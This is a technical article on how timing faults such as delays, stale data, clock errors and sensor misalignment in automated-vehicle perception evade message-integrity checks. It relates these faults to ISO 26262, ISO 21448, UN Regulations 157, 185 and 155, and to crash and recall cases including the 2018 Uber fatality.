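With end-to-end protection, the receiving program handles the response to errors. It gets a check result for each message and an overall status for the stream, so it can discard a single bad scan immediately but wait until the stream becomes invalid before braking.

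### Four timing faults against the four checks

The table shows the results of applying the checks to the timing faults from earlier sections. It lists a single late message separately from a stream that is always late, because the checks give different results for the two.

| Fault | Counter | Checksum | Identifier | Timeout | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message late by more than one check interval | may show a gap | passes | passes | fails | detected |
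| Every message late by the same amount | passes | passes | passes | passes | undetected |
| Repeated message | fails | passes | passes | fails | detected |
| Fresh message carrying old data | passes | passes | passes | passes | undetected |
| Message stamped by a wrong clock | passes | passes | passes | passes | undetected |

AUTOSAR uses a message counter to detect delay, but a counter can detect only a change in delay. If a stream suddenly becomes 500 ms late, five checks in a row find no new message and the stream becomes invalid. Messages then arrive at the normal rate again, numbered in sequence. After enough successful checks, the stream becomes valid again, although its scans still arrive 500 ms late.

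A slowly growing delay may never cause an alarm. Suppose the LiDAR protects its scans and sends one every 100 ms, but the program that forwards them takes 101 ms per scan, so scans queue up. The delay grows by 1 ms per scan, and about every ten seconds one check finds no new scan. The data still passes under a rule that requires three successes in five checks, because these failures are isolated. After 50 seconds the scans arrive 500 ms late, and an object approaching at 10 m/s is 5 m closer than it appears.

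The age check from the previous section would reveal both delays, but only if the clocks are correct.

A repeated message is the easiest of these faults to detect because its counter has not changed. The check can still miss a repeat if the counter is short. At ten messages a second, an 8-bit counter repeats every 25.6 seconds, so a message from exactly that long ago would have the expected number. A longer counter makes this very unlikely.

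Software that otherwise works normally can send old data in a fresh message. For example, a program can send the planner a list of detected objects every 30 ms. If the detector hangs, the program keeps sending the last list, each time with a new counter value and a correct checksum. The planner then receives a regular stream of messages describing a scene from several seconds ago. The simulated Autoware crash described earlier followed a similar pattern, with old LiDAR scans under current timestamps.

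AUTOSAR partly addresses this with a function that lets a program pass on the fault status of its input when it sends its own message. AUTOSAR intends the function mainly for programs that translate between two kinds of communication, and it would help here only if the sending program recognized that the detector had stopped. A more general solution is to number each measurement at capture and carry that number through every later program. The planner could then detect that the object list still came from the same scan.

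Neither method helps if the LiDAR keeps resending an old scan and numbering it as new. Detecting that fault requires checking the content, for example by comparing the scans with the car's measured motion.

The four checks also fail to detect a wrong clock. If the LiDAR's clock is 60 ms ahead, the sender calculates the checksum over a message that already contains the wrong timestamp. The message arrives unchanged, so the checksum matches, and the fusion computer pairs the scan with the wrong image.

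### What integrity level the shared time needs

An age check can detect a steady delay that the counter cannot detect, but part of the safety requirement then falls on the clocks. If an ASIL D safety goal depends on that check, or on pairing images and scans by timestamp, the shared time also needs ASIL D unless something else detects its errors soon enough. If the car uses the shared time only to label entries in a diagnostic log, ordinary quality management may be enough. A network standard therefore cannot set one safety level for shared time in all cars.

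The required detection time depends on how fast the clock error grows. In the earlier example, the errors in two timestamps may differ by up to 30 ms. If a LiDAR and a camera lose synchronization and drift apart by 0.2 ms every second, they take 150 seconds to reach that limit, so a check every few seconds is enough. A 60 ms jump exceeds the limit immediately. The car then has about as little time to respond as with the frozen LiDAR, so the software has to catch the jump within a few scans.

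End-to-end protection is a poor fit for the time messages themselves because it relies on the content staying the same from sender to receiver. Each gPTP switch adds its own delay to the message's correction field, so it must also recalculate any checksum that covers that field. If a faulty switch adds 60 ms too much and then calculates a new checksum, the next device receives a valid message with the wrong time. The safety argument must therefore cover every switch between the grandmaster and a sensor.

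A carmaker could develop the grandmaster, the switches and all the sensor clocks to the required level. ISO 26262 also allows ASIL decomposition, which divides a safety requirement between sufficiently independent elements so that each can have a lower ASIL. For example, two elements that each meet ASIL B can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. Decomposition does not relax the standard's requirements for random hardware failures.

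Decomposition of the time source could mean using two grandmasters with separate crystals and separate routes through the network. A hot standby that copies its time from the main grandmaster would not qualify. If the car can slow down and stop without relying on the shared time, it only has to detect that the two sources disagree and does not have to identify which one is wrong. The program that compares the sources then becomes safety-critical, since its failure would leave a wrong time undetected.

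The AUTOSAR clock checks described earlier could also be part of such a design. For example, the separate validation program could have a higher ASIL than the ordinary synchronization software.

IEEE 802.1DG, the 2025 automotive TSN profile, gives carmakers and suppliers a common selection of TSN functions for Ethernet inside vehicles, which makes it easier to combine devices from different manufacturers. The carmaker must still choose the ASIL and prove that the car meets it. The rule for deciding when a grandmaster is faulty also affects the time budget. If the car waits for three bad time messages at intervals of 125 ms before it switches to the standby, it can use up to 375 ms of the fault-tolerant time interval before any reaction begins.

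## How standards and regulations treat timing limits that are not malfunctions

A car can meet its timing specification and still be too slow for a driving situation. This kind of hazard falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262, while UN regulations state which collisions the car has to avoid. The UN rule now in force for automated lane keeping limits the car's total reaction time but sets no separate limits on perception delay or misalignment. The broader UN rules adopted in 2026 rely mainly on the manufacturer's own safety argument.

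### How ISO 21448 treats a motorcycle that the sensors lose

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate. The weakness can be an insufficiency of specification, meaning the engineers specified the wrong thing, or a performance insufficiency, meaning the technology cannot do what the scene requires. A triggering condition is the feature of a scene that turns such a weakness into dangerous behavior.

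Suppose a car's camera and LiDAR both take 10 measurements a second, with correct clocks but no common trigger. The software pairs each scan with the closest image, so the two can be up to 50 ms apart, which the specification allows. The software keeps an object only if the camera's box and the LiDAR's box overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5. The table shows what happens to vehicles crossing from the side when the gap is the full 50 ms.

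| Crossing vehicle | Length (m) | Speed (km/h) | Displacement (m) | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.09 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.66 | kept |
| Car | 4.09 | 100 | 1.39 | 0.49 | lost |
| Motorcycle | 2.10 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.58 | kept |
| Motorcycle | 2.10 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | lost |

The performance insufficiency is that the software cannot match short, fast objects in data taken 50 ms apart. The triggering condition is a motorcycle crossing at more than about 50 km/h. If the engineers considered only cars in city traffic when they chose 50 ms, the specification was also insufficient.

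Under ISO 21448, engineers look for such combinations, estimate the risk and change the design if the risk is too high. In this example, they could trigger the camera as the laser sweeps past, or keep objects that only one sensor detects and accept more false alarms. They could also restrict the car to roads without crossing traffic. Reducing the pairing tolerance to 20 ms would raise the motorcycle's limit to about 126 km/h, but without a common trigger the software would often have no acceptable pair.

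The standard also requires engineers to look for hazardous scenes nobody has thought of, and timing makes this harder. The car misses a motorcycle travelling at 60 km/h only when the misalignment exceeds 42 ms. If the misalignment is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 50 ms, that happens in about one encounter in six. Because both sensors run at the same rate, the misalignment hardly changes during an encounter, so the car either detects or misses the motorcycle throughout. A team that tested the scene once would probably not find the problem. To find it reliably, they would have to set the misalignment to its permitted maximum.

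### What four other standards ask about timing

The other main standards for automated driving also leave numerical timing limits to the manufacturer, though some address timing more directly than others.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), addresses timing most directly. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe. Timing is one of the topics the argument must address. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail thresholds, so the manufacturer chooses a latency limit and defends it. An assessor could reasonably ask how old data can be before the planner stops using it, and for evidence that the car would detect a mismatch between two sensor clocks.

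IEEE 2846, *Assumptions in Models for Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior* (2022), covers the response time of other road users but does not limit that of the automated car. Any model that decides whether a maneuver is safe has to assume how quickly other drivers will react. The standard requires developers to state such assumptions but does not prescribe their values. An assessor could still ask for the automated car's response time, because the safe-distance formula described earlier needs it whenever the automated car is following another vehicle.

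*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping, gives values for one such assumption, the time another driver takes to start braking. When the automated car changes lanes, a faster vehicle approaching from behind must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². The regulation assumes that the vehicle's driver starts braking 0.4 s after the maneuver begins if the car has already detected the vehicle's full width for at least a second while moving sideways, and 1.4 s after it begins otherwise. For a car at 100 km/h and an approaching vehicle at 130 km/h, the required gap is 43 m in the first case and 51 m in the second. Slow perception can therefore increase the required gap by delaying the start of the one-second detection period.

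Engineers following ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), derive safety requirements for the car's AI components and show that the training and test data suit their intended use. An assessor could infer that the test data should include the delays the car will encounter on the road. Testing only on synchronized data would not have shown how badly late images affected the Zoox detector with ordinary training.

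ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the design, verification and validation of the whole system. It is therefore a suitable place to ask for an end-to-end time budget, because the total delay can be too long even when every supplier meets its own limit, as in the earlier example of three timed tasks.

### The reaction times hidden in UN Regulation 157

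Regulation 157 has been in force since January 22, 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Its current version, from January 2023, allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. Nothing may cut across the car's path on such a road, which rules out the motorcycle in the example above. Later proposals have dealt with other matters, including activation across several countries and, in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), the roads on which a car may change lanes.

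The United Nations regulation requires a manufacturer to declare how many meters ahead the car can detect a target, and the minimum depends on the top speed. The minimums above 60 km/h are based on braking at 5 m/s². Subtracting the braking distance from the required range and dividing by the speed gives the time left before the car must start braking. The table applies the same braking rate to 60 km/h for comparison.

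| Top speed (km/h) | Required range (m) | Braking distance at 5 m/s² (m) | Time left before braking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 27.8 | 1.09 |
| 80 | 60 | 49.4 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 90 | 77.2 | 0.46 |
| 130 | 150 | 130.4 | 0.54 |

At motorway speeds, about half a second remains. But the regulation defines detection range as the distance at which the system can recognize a target and generate a control signal. Read literally, this means perception has finished by the time the car is 150 m from the target, and the half second is for the brakes. A manufacturer with slow perception can therefore compensate with longer-range sensors. At the average delay of 522 ms that He and Shi measured, a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to pick up a stationary vehicle at about 169 m to react at 150 m.

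Longer range does not help when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. For this case, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the speed difference between the two vehicles. The time to collision is the gap divided by *v*, measured when the other vehicle's front tire is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The other vehicle must be the slower of the two and keep its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that moment.

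The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes immediately at 6 m/s². The 0.35 s allows for everything that has to happen before that braking. Adding the 0.72 s gives 1.07 s from the first visible sideways movement to full braking. The car uses part of that time to distinguish a lane change from ordinary wandering within the lane.

This is the regulation's nearest equivalent to a limit on latency. The average of 0.52 s reported by He and Shi would fit within it. Their 99th-percentile total of 1.04 s would leave 0.03 s for the sensors and brakes, but that total is probably too high, and their research vehicle was not built to meet this regulation.

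The regulation also leaves little margin for delay. With a speed difference of 10 m/s, it requires the car to avoid a collision when the gap is 11.8 m. If braking starts 100 ms too late, the car has 1 m too little room and hits the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 12 km/h. A clock error that hides 100 ms of delay has a similar effect, because it makes the time to collision look 100 ms longer than it is.

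An annex to the regulation describes a careful human driver, as guidance on which collisions a car should be able to prevent. One version of this driver takes 0.4 s to recognize a risk and then 0.75 s to start braking, or 1.15 s in total. A second version reacts 0.75 s after identifying the need to. An authority compares the car with this driver, so these times are not limits on the car's perception.

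When the vehicle ahead brakes, the time available to respond depends on how hard it brakes. At 60 km/h the regulation requires a gap of at least 26.7 m. If both vehicles brake at 6 m/s², the rear car has 1.6 s to respond. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car still brakes at 6 m/s², the rear car has 1.25 s. The regulation requires the rear car to cope with the full braking performance of the vehicle ahead, but the minimum track test requires a deceleration of only 6 m/s². A car with a latency problem could therefore pass the test and still fail the requirement.

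### What an assessor can ask under Regulation 157

The regulation also covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It uses the term "operational safety" for the absence of unreasonable risk from causes such as missed detections, fog or driver error. Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and in the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448. The regulation also states that a single perception malfunction "without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event. The manufacturer must describe its strategy for preventing this and convince the testing body that the strategy is safe.

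Under one documentation rule, the manufacturer must state the priorities of signals that share a data path if these could affect performance or safety. This would apply to a LiDAR and two cameras sharing one Ethernet link. The rule does not require the manufacturer to state the resulting network delays, so an assessor who wants the worst-case delay has to request it.

An assessor must also feed in signals that imitate a fault in at least one unit and check how the system reacts. The assessor could choose a late or wrongly timestamped LiDAR scan, but could instead choose a LiDAR that sends nothing, which is much easier to detect. The regulation names hardware-in-the-loop testing as one suitable form of validation but does not specify what the tests must cover.

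The regulation sets an explicit accuracy requirement for timestamps only in the recorder that stores events such as emergency maneuvers and collisions. These timestamps must be accurate to within 1 s, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 36 m. The record must also show the order of events that share a timestamp. One-second accuracy is enough to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but far too coarse to reveal a 60 ms misalignment between sensors.

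### The UN rules for automated driving systems adopted in 2026

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel texts on automated driving in general. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

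Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation is not directly binding. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that each country decides whether to write it into national law, and considers it almost certain that the United States will not.

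Sidley also reports that the draft global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. The system has to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and its driving must not cause a collision. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, run an audited safety management system and monitor its cars after sale, rather than pass a fixed test. The UN meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the same approach for both texts. A numerical limit on perception delay or misalignment would not fit this approach, and by Sidley's account the draft global regulation has none.

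*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, an article by the testing-software company Foretellix, quotes the parts of Regulation 185 on test scenarios. These require the manufacturer to cover normal driving, critical situations that require prompt action, and failures, and to explain how it measures whether its tests cover the conditions in which the car will operate. The crossing motorcycle would be a critical situation, since nothing has failed.

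These conditions describe the road and the traffic, so a test matrix can look complete even if it never varies the state of the car's computers. Tests of the same junction at 200 ms and 500 ms of latency would count as one scenario unless the manufacturer treats latency as a test variable. Under the quoted rules, an assessor can question whether the tests are suitable, so they could ask for runs at the highest latency the specification allows.

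In September 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, because it is hard to see how their single AI model reaches a decision. Such a model need not produce a separate list of objects whose age an assessor could check. If it doesn't, the only timing the assessor can check is the delay from sensor to command.

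The European Commission has proposed indicators for monitoring cars in service. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.83. Both could help identify a car that consistently reacts late. But if the car calculates them from its own delayed data, hidden latency distorts them too, making approaching vehicles seem further away than they are.

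GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers would report repeated failures to meet the driving requirements. Repeated late braking would then be reportable, whatever the cause. Finding the cause depends on what the car records. A correction to the draft from April 2026 requires cars to store images from 7 s before to 7 s after a triggering event. Those images could show when a motorcycle came into view. To work out how late the car detected it, investigators would also need the car's object list, with timestamps accurate to well under 100 ms.

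National rules can be stricter than the global regulation. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports. For cars that drive themselves under defined conditions, the national standards were to add more detailed technical requirements than the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

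### Deliberate interference with timing

ISO 21448 leaves attacks to cybersecurity standards, chiefly ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Under that standard, engineers assess what an attacker could damage, how serious the result would be and how feasible the attack is, then decide how to treat the risk.

For the shared clock, the analysis might start with the property to protect, which is the correctness of the time that all sensors follow. An attacker who controls one device on the network could send false time messages, causing the software to pair images with the wrong scans, as it did on the Raspberry Pi testbed. This could cause a crash, so the impact is severe. The attack requires access to the car's internal network, which makes it less feasible than jamming a sensor from the roadside. Engineers might add AUTOSAR's integrity check, but it does not prevent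 delay, so the analysis should list delay as a separate threat.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system and show that it has dealt with the risks to each vehicle type before that type can be approved. The threats listed in the regulation's annex include forged satellite-positioning messages, which can disturb timing by giving the grandmaster clock a false time, and floods of useless data, which can disturb it by filling the network's queues. Regulation 157 requires compliance with Regulation 155, so an approved lane-keeping system has to withstand such attacks, although neither regulation specifies a permitted clock error.

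Some timing attacks do not use the network. For example, Chen and colleagues slowed a detector with a manipulated camera image. A crowded junction can also slow a detector, though much less, and that case falls under ISO 21448. Analyses of the attack and of the crowded junction may lead to the same remedy, such as a cap on the number of candidate objects the software processes per image. If separate teams do the analyses, each may assume that the other has covered it.

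### What crash investigations and recalls show

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a clear public example of a harmful delay that was not a malfunction. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car first detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 s before impact. The software kept reclassifying her and discarded her earlier path each time, so it could not predict where she was going. It did not detect the danger until 1.2 s before impact.

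The software then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had designed to avoid reactions to false alarms. The car travelled about 19 m in that second. The investigators gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Every sensor delivered its data, so the message checks described in the previous section would not have detected a problem. An ISO 21448 analysis should have covered the case where a pedestrian crosses outside a crosswalk and the car waits a second before braking.

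In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars running a test version of its driver-assistance software because of a software fault. According to Tesla's filing with the US road-safety regulator, an update could interrupt communication between two chips when a car woke from standby. The neural networks that process video on one of the chips then ran less consistently than expected. This produced wrong speed estimates for other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings or automatic braking. Because the filing attributes these errors to irregular processing, it is evidence of harm from jitter but not from clock drift.

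US law requires a rearview camera's image to appear within 2 s of the start of reversing. In 2025, Ford recalled about 1.1 million vehicles because a software error could delay or freeze the image, or stop it from appearing. An inspector can check the 2 s limit with a stopwatch because both events are visible from the driver's seat. A timing misalignment between a camera and a LiDAR has no visible sign. If it keeps a car from detecting a motorcycle and the two collide, the crash report may record only the failure to detect, and no one will look for a timing fault unless the stored data contain accurate capture times.
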